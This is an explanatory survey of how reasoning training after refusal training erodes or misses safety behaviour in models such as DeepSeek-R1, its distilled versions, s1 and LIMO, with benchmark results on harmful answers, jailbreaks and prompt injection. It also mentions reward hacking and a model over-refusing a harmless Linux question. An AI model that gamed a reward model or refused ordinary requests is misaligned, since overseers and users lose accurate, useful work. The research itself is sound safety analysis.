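# Safety coverage of reasoning and tool-use abilities trained after refusal training

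## What the training stages are and what safety training covers

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it in stages. One or more of these stages usually teach it to decline harmful requests, such as those for help with fraud. Other stages teach it to solve mathematics problems, write code, reason at length before answering, or operate software. When these capability stages come after refusal training and contain little or no safety data, they may weaken refusals the model had already learned, or they may teach an ability that refusal training didn't cover. Safety coverage is the range of inputs, output forms and abilities over which safety training shapes the model's behaviour, and either problem leaves a gap in it.

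### From raw text to a reasoning model

The first stage, pretraining, trains a model to give a high probability to each next token (a word or a fragment of one) in an enormous body of text, largely from the web. This produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages, shows how the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The continuation names George W. Bush, then moves on to senators, a gambling law and the calendar. Tülu 3, an assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, answers the same prompt in two sentences.

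Most of the training time goes into the base model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models whose data and intermediate versions are all public. The team pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then ran a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens with more mathematics and code, and a shorter stage on long documents. For the larger model, these stages took about 47 days, and everything afterwards took about nine. The midtraining data included some instructions and thinking traces (the text a reasoning model writes before its final answer), so the boundary between base and later training is not sharp.

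Post-training is all the training that comes after the base model. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers supply prompts with example responses and train the model to imitate them by raising the probability it gives to the responses' tokens. The result is an instruction-tuned model, which follows requests in chat. When a stronger model wrote the examples, the procedure is called distillation.

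In preference training, each example is a prompt with two responses, one marked as better. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict which response people would prefer, then adjust the language model until its responses score well. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. Lambert describes the result of preference training as mostly a change in style and manner, with a smaller gain in ability.

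Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no example responses. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced it as a separate stage, in which the model earns a reward only when a check confirms that its output is correct. The problems have checkable answers, such as a sum with a known result or a program that must pass a test. The model writes several attempts at each problem, the check marks them, and training raises the probability of the attempts that passed. The cycle then repeats. According to Lambert, such runs may revisit the same problems hundreds or thousands of times, while imitation training goes through its data once or twice. At scale, RLVR produces a reasoning model, which writes a long thinking trace before it answers. A plain correctness check scores only the final answer, so the content of the trace does not affect the reward.

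Each training stage normally starts from the weights the previous one produced. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes this sequence for a small model, OLMo 2 1B: imitation training starts from the end of midtraining, preference training from the imitation model, a first round of RLVR from the preference-trained model, and a second round from the result of the first. This order is conventional, but developers of reasoning models have departed from it. Ettinger and colleagues trained their reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, from the base model, and DeepSeek-R1 also began from a base model. A reasoning model with that history may have had no chat refusals to lose when its reasoning training began. These examples conflict with the claim by Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, that current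 reasoning models all grow out of well-trained chat models. Their claim that reasoning models share the structure of chat models holds up better.

### The RLVR objective

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, give the quantity that RLVR tries to make as large as possible. In slightly simplified notation it is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; Y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[f(x, Y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

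Here π is the model in training, which assigns a probability to every possible response. D is the set of training prompts, x is one prompt from it, and Y is a response that the model generates to x. The function f is the check, which equals 1 if the response is correct and 0 if not. E is an average over prompts and responses, so the first term is the share of responses that pass the check.

The second term is a penalty for moving away from the reference model π_ref, usually a frozen copy of the model as it stood when the stage began. The coefficient β sets how much that movement costs. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, defined for two probability distributions P and Q as

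$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{y} P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when P and Q are identical, and it grows quickly when P assigns substantial probability to responses that Q makes very unlikely. No one can sum over all possible texts, so developers have the model in training write responses, compute the log-probability of each under both models, and average the difference.

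Suppose the reference model refuses a certain harmful request 95% of the time, and the trained model refuses it 50% of the time. Counting only two outcomes, refusal and compliance, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.95) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.05), or about 0.83. Cho and colleagues set β to 0.0001 for a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.001 for one with 32 billion. At the larger value, this drop in refusals would reduce the reward by less than 0.001, while one correct answer earns 1.

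Even that small penalty applies only if the harmful request is among the training prompts, because developers compute the penalty on responses to prompts from D. If D contains only mathematics, the penalty measures how far the model has moved on mathematics. It may still protect refusals indirectly by keeping the whole network closer to where it began, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. Many developers also omit the penalty. Lambert lists several reasoning models, including Magistral and Skywork OR-1, whose developers removed the KL penalty so that the model could explore more freely over long runs.

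### Why a stage without safety data can change refusals

Refusal training uses the same methods as the rest of post-training. In imitation training, developers pair harmful requests with refusals for the model to copy. In preference training, they train the model to favor refusing these requests over complying. In reinforcement learning, they can reward the model for refusing.

The amount of safety training in each stage depends on the data. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark whose models follow an adapted version of the Tülu 3 recipe, lists roughly 111,000 examples from three safety and refusal collections in its post-training data. Its RLVR stage uses two sets of mathematics problems and a set of prompts with checkable formatting instructions, so a model trained this way sees harmful requests only before RLVR begins.

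That would do no damage if refusals sat in a part of the network that later training left alone. But the same weights produce every response. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write further training by imitation as a search for a change in the weights, Δθ, that solves

$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \; \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\,(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\; \theta + \Delta\theta).$$

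Further training changes the safety-trained model's weights from θ to θ + Δθ, choosing Δθ to minimize a sum over m training examples. Each example consists of a system prompt s (the standing instructions), a user message u and a target response a, and the sum is small when the changed model gives the target responses high probability. The sum covers only the training examples, so two changes that fit them equally well count as equally good, even if one ruins the model's responses to harmful requests. The model then uses the changed weights for those requests too. Machine-learning researchers have long called the general problem catastrophic forgetting.

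Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal training. They trained two chat models that had already had extensive refusal training, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, for a single pass on Alpaca, a common set of everyday instructions and helpful responses. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the responses from 1 to 5 for harm. The share of responses with the worst rating rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2 and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training on Dolly, another set of ordinary instructions, had a somewhat smaller effect on both models. The researchers also trained Llama-2 with higher learning rates and smaller batches than the official guide recommended, which generally made the effect larger.

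They offered two explanations without deciding between them: forgetting, and an ongoing tension between training a model to be helpful and training it to be harmless. The effect was also much weaker than that of a deliberate attack, in which fine-tuning on ten openly harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. Both models predate reasoning training, and the data taught ordinary instruction-following by imitation. The result showed that a developer can weaken refusals without meaning to, but it did not show how much mathematics training would weaken them, or whether RLVR would do so at all.

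Besides forgetting, safety training may also fail through what Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, called mismatched generalization. Pretraining uses far more text, and more varied text, than safety training does, so a model acquires many abilities that no safety example covers. For instance, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 could read requests written in a computer encoding, and sometimes answered encoded requests that they refused in plain English. Wei and colleagues presented this explanation as a hypothesis, since they could not inspect the companies' training data. They concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which they called safety-capability parity, and that making models larger would not achieve this. Their argument concerned abilities from pretraining, but it applies at least as strongly to abilities added after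 refusal training, because the earlier safety examples could hardly have exercised an ability that the model did not yet have.

### Erosion and missing coverage

Erosion occurs when later training removes a safe behaviour that a model had learned. For example, a chat model might refuse to write a threatening message to a former colleague of the user, but comply with the same request after its developer trains it on mathematics problems.

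Now suppose the developer instead teaches the model to use an email program. The model still refuses to write the threat in chat, but when given the program and told to threaten the colleague, it writes and sends the message. This is missing coverage rather than a loss of the earlier refusal, because the model never had safety training for acting through a tool.

Erosion and missing coverage can look identical in a table of results, but testers need different comparisons to identify them. To show erosion, they need evidence that an earlier version of the model declined the same request, in the same form, before the training stage in question. For missing coverage, there may be no earlier version to test, because the older model could not use the tool. Testers can then give one version of the model the same request in two forms and compare its responses.

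The two failures can be hard to separate in reasoning models. An instruction-tuned model that refuses when it answers directly, but complies once reasoning training has taught it to write a thinking trace first, may show both. Its weights have changed, and its refusal training never included thinking traces. Models trained from a base model raise a different difficulty. Cho and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba mathematics model they used as one starting point, gave harmful answers to 62.6% of one test set before they applied any RLVR. If a model trained from such a starting point scores badly, erosion is probably not the cause.

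### How researchers measure safety

In a standard test, researchers give the model a fixed list of harmful requests, and an automatic judge, usually another language model, labels each response. The harmful-answer rate is the share of these requests that get a harmful answer. Researchers also call it the harmfulness rate, the harmful score or the attack success rate, though some use "score" to mean an average severity rating. Cho and colleagues report both kinds of figure, using a classifier named HarmBench for yes-or-no verdicts and a second model for severity scores from 0 to 4.

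A model's harmful-answer rate depends heavily on the test set and on how answers are judged. In the same experiments, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, gave harmful answers to 14.3% of 1,000 varied harmful prompts and to 27% of 100 prompts about physical safety. On a set of only 40 prompts about polarizing topics, its rate was 10%, with a standard error of almost five percentage points, so a change of three or four points could easily be chance. The rate also depends on the judge's threshold. Qi and colleagues counted only responses with the highest harm rating, which leaves out harmful responses with lower ratings. Comparing rates from different papers is therefore unreliable. It is much better to compare rates before and after training with the same prompts, judge and settings, and both teams designed their experiments that way.

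A low harmful-answer rate can also have causes other than refusal. Wei and colleagues sorted responses into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear responses, which included cases where the model had misunderstood the request. Qi and colleagues found that more passes over harmless data did not always raise the rate, and suspected that overtraining had made the model worse at answering all requests, including harmful ones. For reasoning models, researchers must also decide whether the judge reads the thinking trace, the final answer or both. For a model with tools, a judge that reads only the chat reply will miss whatever the model did through the tool.

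A model can get a perfect score by declining every request, so good tests also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model declines, and include harmless requests that sound alarming. Lambert gives the example of asking how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a running program. Early chat models were known to get this question wrong, and the model in his example declined on the grounds that harming processes or other living beings is unethical.

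## Where safety data entered the first open reasoning models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests. It also released R1-Zero, an earlier experiment, and six smaller models that had learned to reason by imitation. Other groups soon built reasoning models from about a thousand examples. Some of these models learned to refuse before they learned to reason, some afterwards, and some apparently never. The reason for a high rate of harmful answers therefore differs from model to model.

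### R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, with no imitation stage. Two simple rules set the reward by checking whether the final answer was correct and whether the model had put its thinking between the required markers. DeepSeek avoided using a learned reward model at this stage because language models tend to find and exploit errors in such reward models, a problem known as reward hacking.

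The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares attempts at the same question. The model writes a group of G attempts, the rules give them rewards r₁ to r_G, and each attempt gets an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, and only correctness counts, each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. That advantage applies to the whole attempt, including the thinking trace. If the training set contains only reasoning problems, no attempt receives a reward for refusing.

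GRPO includes the KL penalty described earlier, but DeepSeek periodically replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model being trained. In a companion experiment on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, it did so every 400 steps. The penalty therefore limited how fast the model changed more than how far it ended up from its starting point. This made little difference to R1-Zero's safety because its base model had no refusal training to preserve. A developer who used the same method on an instruction-tuned model would get less protection from the penalty than with a fixed reference model.

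### The four stages of DeepSeek-R1

R1-Zero reasoned well, but its traces were hard to read and often mixed languages. DeepSeek started again from V3-Base to make a more usable model.

In the first stage, the "cold start", V3-Base learned to imitate solutions to reasoning problems. R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each of thousands of problems, and DeepSeek kept those with correct answers and readable formatting. DeepSeek-V3, the company's chat model, then tidied the text, and human annotators helped set a conversational style. The stage was meant to make the reasoning readable and give reinforcement learning a steadier start. DeepSeek mentions no harmful requests among the examples.

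DeepSeek next trained the model with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The data included 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 bug fixes, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. This stage rewarded correct answers and reasoning traces that stayed in one language, but had no reward for harmlessness.

The third stage was imitation on a much larger scale. The model from the second stage wrote solutions to reasoning problems, and the team kept the correct ones, about 600,000. It added about 200,000 other examples, covering writing, factual questions, translation and questions about the model itself. It then started again from V3-Base and trained it on the combined set, keeping the text from the earlier stages but not their weights.

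*DeepSeek-R1* divides these 800,000 examples into mathematics, code, science, logic and a general category, with no category for safety. The examples may still have included an unknown number of refusals, because some of the general ones came from the data DeepSeek had used to train V3 for chat.

Harmlessness became an explicit goal only in the fourth stage, a second round of reinforcement learning. The model still received rule-based rewards on reasoning problems, but it now also answered general questions, 12,000 of which concerned harmlessness. Two reward models trained on ranked responses scored its answers, one for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning. The harmlessness model scored the entire response, including the thinking trace, so training could discourage a trace full of dangerous instructions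 even when the final answer was a polite refusal.

DeepSeek used these learned rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps. It had seen reward hacking with the helpfulness reward model in particular, where the reward kept rising while the trained model's performance on programming contests fell.

The stage did change which questions R1 would answer. R1 scored 63.7% on a Chinese test of factual knowledge, and DeepSeek put its score without safety training at over 70%. DeepSeek attributed the gap to the finished model's tendency to refuse certain questions, which the test counts as wrong answers. This result doesn't show how well R1 had learned to refuse dangerous requests. DeepSeek published coding results for R1-Zero, three intermediate versions and the finished R1, but its safety tables leave out the intermediate versions, so outsiders cannot tell from them how much the last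 stage improved safety.

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reduces this history to two steps, reasoning training followed by safety alignment, starting from an instruction-tuned model. The paper calls this a simplification, and it leaves out two details that matter for stage order. R1 was trained from V3-Base, so it never had V3's chat refusals to lose. R1's last stage also continued to train reasoning alongside harmlessness, so it was partly realignment (a separate safety stage after reasoning training) and partly mixed training (safety and capability rewards in the same stage).

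### The distilled R1 models

DeepSeek made the six smaller models by training existing Qwen models from Alibaba and Llama models from Meta to imitate the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage, going through the data two or three times. It did not use reinforcement learning on them, saying that it wanted to show what distillation could do and would leave that to other researchers. R1 had an explicit reward for harmlessness only during reinforcement learning, so the smaller models were never trained with one.

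DeepSeek collected the reasoning examples for the distilled models from an unfinished version of R1, after the first round of reinforcement learning but before the safety stage that introduced the harmlessness reward. Any refusals the distilled models learned from the data probably came from the general examples.

Five of the six starting models in *DeepSeek-R1* are base models: Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-8B. The largest, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, was instruction-tuned. DeepSeek chose it because it reasoned slightly better than Llama 3.1.

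Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, instead named the "Instruct" versions as the starting points for all six distilled models. Huang and colleagues likewise wrote that the 32-billion-parameter distilled model started from an instruction-tuned Qwen model. DeepSeek's account is better evidence because DeepSeek trained the models and lists each starting point next to its learning rate.

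The mistake affects what before-and-after comparisons can prove. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and the distilled R1 model of the same size were trained separately from Qwen2.5-32B. If the distilled model gives more harmful answers, it may never have learned the refusals that Alibaba taught the Instruct model. Comparing the two is still useful to someone choosing between them, but for these five models, a comparison with the instruction-tuned version cannot show that distillation weakened refusals. That would require a comparison with the base model, and base models may refuse rather little, as Cho and colleagues found for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one of the five that DeepSeek started from.

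Zhang and colleagues also conjectured that the smallest model may have learned something about safety from the 800,000 examples, since it recognized risky content slightly better than its supposed parent. That is possible, given the general examples from V3, but the comparison is again between two branches of a model family.

### s1, LIMO and OpenThinker

Other teams did start from instruction-tuned models, and they used very little data. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces, selected for difficulty, diversity and quality. They controlled the length of the model's thinking with a method they called budget forcing, which is applied while the model is in use and doesn't change the weights. If the model was about to stop too early, the software added the word "Wait" to its trace, and the model continued, often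 correcting a mistake. The software could also cut the thinking short.

The first version of s1 used reasoning traces from Google's Gemini. For s1.1, the team replaced them with traces from DeepSeek-R1, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). R1 had been through a harmlessness training stage, but its traces on reasoning problems would contain few, if any, refusals for the new model to learn from.

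*LIMO* (2025) used even fewer examples, 817, and reported 57.1% on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, and 94.8% on MATH, an easier set. According to Huang and colleagues, its starting model was the same instruction-tuned Qwen model that s1.1 used. The name stands for "less is more", the hypothesis that pretraining has already supplied the knowledge and a few well-chosen demonstrations are enough to bring out the reasoning. Like s1 and LIMO, the OpenThinker models are instruction-tuned Qwen models that received further training on reasoning data.

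The starting models already had refusals that further training could weaken. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the instruction-tuned Qwen model gave harmful answers to only 16.7% of 1,000 harmful prompts before any reasoning training. The reasoning sets had only 817 or 1,000 examples, but the number of examples is a poor guide to how much training changes a model. Qi and colleagues had already shown this with a ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, although their examples were openly harmful and the reasoning examples were not.

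### What the developers tested

The original version of *DeepSeek-R1* tested R1 on knowledge, mathematics, code, long documents and writing, but included no safety benchmark. Its only comment on the effect of safety training was about Chinese factual questions. A later revision added a long safety report covering six public benchmarks, DeepSeek's own 1,120 questions in Chinese and English, a translated set in 50 languages, and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals).

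DeepSeek ran many of these tests both with and without the "risk control system" of its official service. The system checks each user message against a list of keywords. If a message matches, DeepSeek-V3 reviews the exchange against written safety standards, and the service can withdraw the response. The system is not part of the model's weights, so only the results without it show what training had achieved. People who download R1 must build their own system, as DeepSeek advised.

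The added report tested R1 and V3 but none of the distilled models. DeepSeek published only mathematics, science and coding results for those, even though they were the versions most people could run on their own hardware.

In June 2026, Kini, Reddy and colleagues published *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, an audit that surveyed release reports more widely. They recorded no safety evaluation for s1, s1.1, Alibaba's Qwen3 family or DeepScaleR, a small open model for mathematics. They did find safety evaluations for the older Qwen2.5 models and for commercial systems such as o1 and Claude Opus 4.6.

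The survey lists the distilled R1 models as having a safety evaluation, which DeepSeek's own tables do not support. According to the caption, model releases "consistently evaluate safety", yet three of the five open entries below it have a cross in the safety column. The entries for s1, Qwen3 and DeepScaleR are therefore best treated as the auditors' interpretation of those models' reports. A missing evaluation means only that users had no published safety measurement when the model came out; the developer may still have used safety data.

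In the table below, "before", "during" and "after" refer to the training that taught each model to reason.

| Model | Starting model | Reasoning method | Safety data before | Safety data during | Safety data after | Safety results at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3-Base | Reinforcement learning | None | None | None | None |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | Imitation and reinforcement learning | None | None listed; possibly some in the general examples | 12,000 harmlessness questions, alongside more reasoning training | None at first; added in a later revision |
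| Five distilled R1 models | Base versions of Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math and Llama 3.1 | Imitation | None | None listed; possibly some in the general examples | None | None |
| Distilled R1, 70 billion parameters | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Imitation | Yes, in the starting model | None listed; possibly some in the general examples | None | None |
| s1 and s1.1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation | Yes, in the starting model | None described | None described | None, according to Kini and colleagues |
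| LIMO | Instruction-tuned Qwen, 32 billion parameters | Imitation | Yes, in the starting model | None described | None described | Not covered by Kini and colleagues |

### Three orders of training

s1, s1.1, LIMO, OpenThinker and the distilled Llama model with 70 billion parameters had safety training first, then reasoning training alone. The reasoning training can erode the refusals a model has already learned, because the new data contains little or nothing to maintain them. This order also leaves the thinking trace without safety coverage. Making the reasoning model answer without a trace can separate the two failures. If it then refuses as reliably as its parent did, the old refusals have survived and the problem lies in the trace.

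DeepSeek trained R1 to reason before training it to be harmless. No further stage followed, so DeepSeek's own training could not weaken the harmlessness training, although anyone who fine-tunes the released weights still can. The main risk is that the safety stage missed some of the model's existing abilities. It did cover the thinking trace, which is a considerable advantage over refusal training that covers only direct answers. But its questions were all in Chinese or English, and DeepSeek acknowledged that the preceding imitation data consisted mostly of single exchanges, which might limit the model in longer conversations. DeepSeek later measured more unsafe answers from R1 than from V3, but this is not evidence that later training weakened R1's safety training, because the two models share only a base model.

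R1-Zero had no safety stage, and DeepSeek describes none for the five distilled models that began from base models. These are the clearest cases of missing coverage, because the models had few or no learned refusals for reasoning training to erode. Their developers would have to add safety behaviour for the first time, both in chat and in the reasoning trace, whereas the developers of s1 could at least hope that some of Alibaba's earlier safety training remained.

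## How much safety the first open reasoning models lost

Within months of R1's release, several research groups had tested it and its distilled versions on harmful requests. Most compared a reasoning model with a chat model trained separately from the same base model. The 70-billion-parameter distilled Llama model allows a stricter comparison, because DeepSeek made it from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which had already learned to refuse. The distilled model was less safe than Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on most tests, by widely varying amounts, and safer on two.

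### The distilled Llama model and its parent

In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested both Llama models, R1, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's closed reasoning model o3-mini. Their largest test, Air-Bench, covers risks named in government regulations and company policies. In three cybersecurity tests, they asked the models to help with known attack techniques, to misuse a code interpreter (a tool that runs programs), and to deceive a simulated victim with messages tailored to that person ("spear phishing"). They also tried jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions inserted into a model's input to override its original ones).

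GPT-4o judged the responses to the first four tests. An answer to an Air-Bench, attack or code request counted as unsafe if it contained any information that helped with the request. A phishing conversation counted as unsafe if the tested model attempted the deception in any turn. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses or successful attacks.

| Test | Size | Llama 3.3 | Distilled Llama | V3 | R1 | o3-mini |
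|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air-Bench | 5,694 | 47.1 | 54.0 | 61.2 | 48.4 | 29.9 |
| Attack techniques | 377 | 72.9 | 77.7 | 85.4 | 92.6 | 19.1 |
| Code interpreter | 500 | 29.6 | 56.8 | 17.8 | 50.4 | 4.6 |
| Spear phishing | 200 | 96.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 5.0 |
| Jailbreaks | 810 | 82.1 | 74.6 | 84.6 | 73.9 | 56.6 |
| Prompt injection | 251 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 34.3 | 40.2 | 15.5 |

The distilled model's clearest loss was on the code interpreter test, where its unsafe rate nearly doubled. The seven-point rise on Air-Bench is also too large to be chance, given the number of prompts, but the five-point rise on attack techniques could be chance. The parent model already had little safety on phishing, so the distilled model could not lose much there.

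Zhou and colleagues concluded that distillation had made the model less safe on every safety test, but their jailbreak results contradict this. Fewer jailbreaks worked on the distilled model than on its parent, and the researchers saw cases in which a reasoning model identified the danger in its thinking trace and then answered more safely. Results also varied across Air-Bench categories. For example, the parent was more than 20 points safer on security risks, but the distilled model was 11 points safer on hate and toxicity.

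On 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, a test of over-refusal, the distilled model fully or partly refused 5.2%, compared with 3.2% for its parent. The difference is only five prompts, but it suggests that the model had not simply become more willing to answer everything, even though it refused fewer harmful requests than its parent.

*SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared the same two models by asking GPT-4o which of their responses to a harmful request was safer. Over 350 pairs, GPT-4o judged the parent's response safer in 45.7% and the distilled model's safer in 32.3%. The second figure is a share of comparisons, although the paper's caption presents it as the distilled model's share of safe responses, so it can't be compared with a harmful-answer rate. In a second comparison, the distilled model was safer than the original Llama 3.1 base model on 76.6% of requests, so it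 had kept some of its parent's safety training or learned some safe behaviour from the distillation data.

In Chinese, by contrast, the distilled Llama model gave fewer harmful replies than its parent, though it was worse at recognizing risky content. Zhang and colleagues tested both models on CHiSafetyBench, which has multiple-choice questions about recognizing risky content and open questions that a model should refuse. The distilled model answered 82.6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, against 87.4% for its parent. It refused 55.1% of the open questions, against 52.5%, and its share of harmful replies was 3.5%, against 6.9%. Zhang and colleagues did not name the judge or give the size of either set, though their percentages fit 1,567 multiple-choice questions and 463 open ones. They suggested that Llama had seen little Chinese in pretraining and that the distillation data had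 partly made up for this. The open questions covered only discrimination and violations of social values, not hacking or code execution, where Zhou and colleagues found the largest loss.

Averaged over all six distilled models, the changes in Chinese were small. The refusal rate was 59.4%, against 60.7% for the instruction-tuned models that Zhang and colleagues treated as the starting points, and the rate of harmful replies was 3.1%, against 5.6%. Responsible replies, which offer constructive guidance, fell further, from 55.6% to 50.7%. Five of the six comparisons are between separately trained branches of a model family, so the averages are weak evidence of what distillation removed. They also combine increases and decreases in harmful replies. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave none and its distilled counterpart gave a few, while the rate for the smallest mathematics model fell from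 15.8% to 7.1% . On discrimination, all six distilled models refused less often than their counterparts.

The loss of safety varies among other reasoning models made from instruction-tuned parents. Huang and colleagues found a rise from 16.7% to 60.4% after reasoning training on an instruction-tuned Qwen model. Jiang and colleagues trace two other reasoning models, Alibaba's QwQ and the NovaSky group's Sky-T1, to the same parent, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. On StrongReject, a set of 310 requests that violate usage policies, QwQ gave safe responses to 97.1% and Sky-T1 to 51.4%. The gap was smaller on 250 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, at 64.0% against 50.4%. Something in the data or method must have caused the difference, but comparing finished models cannot isolate it.

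### R1 compared with DeepSeek-V3

R1 and V3 share only a base model, so comparing them shows which of DeepSeek's two training recipes produced the safer model, but not whether reasoning training made a model less safe.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tested R1 and V3 on 200 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Llama-Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, judged 30.0% of R1's responses and 18.0% of V3's to be harmful. The rates were lower for two much smaller instruction-tuned models, at 13.5% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.5% for Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct.

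Half of the difference between R1 and V3 over the whole test came from one category, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, where R1 answered 46.4% of requests harmfully and V3 3.6%. These percentages imply that R1 answered 13 of 28 requests harmfully and V3 answered one. The models did equally well on harassment, and both did badly on misinformation, where R1 answered 58.8% of requests harmfully and V3 50.0%.

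Zhou and colleagues also found a mixed pattern. R1 was almost 13 points safer than V3 on Air-Bench, but much less safe when asked to misuse a code interpreter. DeepSeek had trained R1 on 12,000 questions about harmlessness. The results may differ because R1 learned from these questions to recognize common policy violations better than specialized technical ones, but DeepSeek has not published enough about the questions for anyone to check this.

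Harmful-answer rates also don't measure how useful the harmful answers are, so a reasoning model can become more dangerous without refusing any less often. Zhou and colleagues took the Air-Bench questions that both models in a pair had answered unsafely and scored the answers with two reward models trained to predict helpfulness. The answers from R1 and the distilled Llama model generally scored higher than those from V3 and Llama 3.3, respectively, and were more detailed and better organized. In the phishing test, where Llama 3.3 graded the attackers' skill from 0 to 5, R1 averaged 2.89 and V3 averaged 2.17. Both attempted the deception in every conversation, so their harmful-answer rates were the same.

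### DeepSeek's own assessment

The safety report that DeepSeek added to *DeepSeek-R1* describes the model as moderately safe without the company's risk control system. The rating is based on a test of 9,330 questions in 50 languages. Without risk control, R1 scored 74.2%, close to V3 (75.3%) and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o (75.2%). With risk control, it scored 85.9%, near the top score of 88.3%, from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

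DeepSeek gave five points for a safe and informative answer, four for a refusal and none for an unsafe answer, then divided the total by the maximum, so these scores are not the percentage of answers that were harmless. A model that refused every question would score 80%, higher than R1 without risk control. The comparison with GPT-4o is also between R1's weights alone and a commercial service that may have had its own filters.

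DeepSeek's figures agree more closely with the outside results on the 1,120 Chinese and English questions behind the multilingual test, where GPT-4o was the judge. Without risk control, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of the questions, V3 to 17.6% and the older GPT-4o to 22.0%. DeepSeek nevertheless praises R1's handling of questions about illegal and criminal behaviour. R1's unsafe rate in that category was 28.9% without risk control, the highest of any model listed, and the praise fits only its 6.6% rate with risk control on.

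R1 looks safer in averages over public benchmarks than it does on harder tests. DeepSeek used six benchmarks. R1 averaged 96.1% on five of them, the same as GPT-4o, but one of those five measures social bias in answers to ordinary questions, which has little to do with refusing dangerous requests. On the sixth, HarmBench, R1 scored 35.0% without risk control, compared with 67.0% for V3 and 72.7% for GPT-4o. DeepSeek attributed R1's low score to requests for copyrighted material, such as the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World".

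So the accounts differ less in their measurements than in what they compare R1 with. DeepSeek compared it with an older GPT-4o and emphasized the results of the complete service, while Zhou and colleagues compared it with o3-mini, which was safer on every harmful test in their study. DeepSeek's results are still useful to people who use the service, where risk control cut unsafe answers to the 1,120 questions from 25.2% to 8.5% but raised refusals from 5.6% to 27.3%.

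### Safer responses without a thinking trace

Jiang and colleagues tested 12 reasoning models, including R1 and all six of its distilled versions, using Llama-Guard to judge the thinking trace and the answer together. Within the R1 family, the share of safe responses on StrongReject ranged from 19.2% for the smallest distilled model to 84.7% for R1. The team concluded that safety improves with size. But R1 had a harmlessness training stage that the distilled models lacked, and the largest distilled model was built from an instruction-tuned model, so size is only one possible reason.

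They then varied how much the distilled models could think, without further training. In the first setting, they began each response with an empty thinking section, so the model went straight to its answer. In the second, they supplied one short thought saying that the model could answer without much thinking. In the third, they lengthened the trace by budget forcing, the method the s1 team had used, until the model had tried to stop ten times or the trace had reached 10,000 tokens. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses on StrongReject.

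| Distilled model | Normal thinking | No thinking | One short thought | Extended thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 80.8 | 4.8 | 28.8 | 69.0 |
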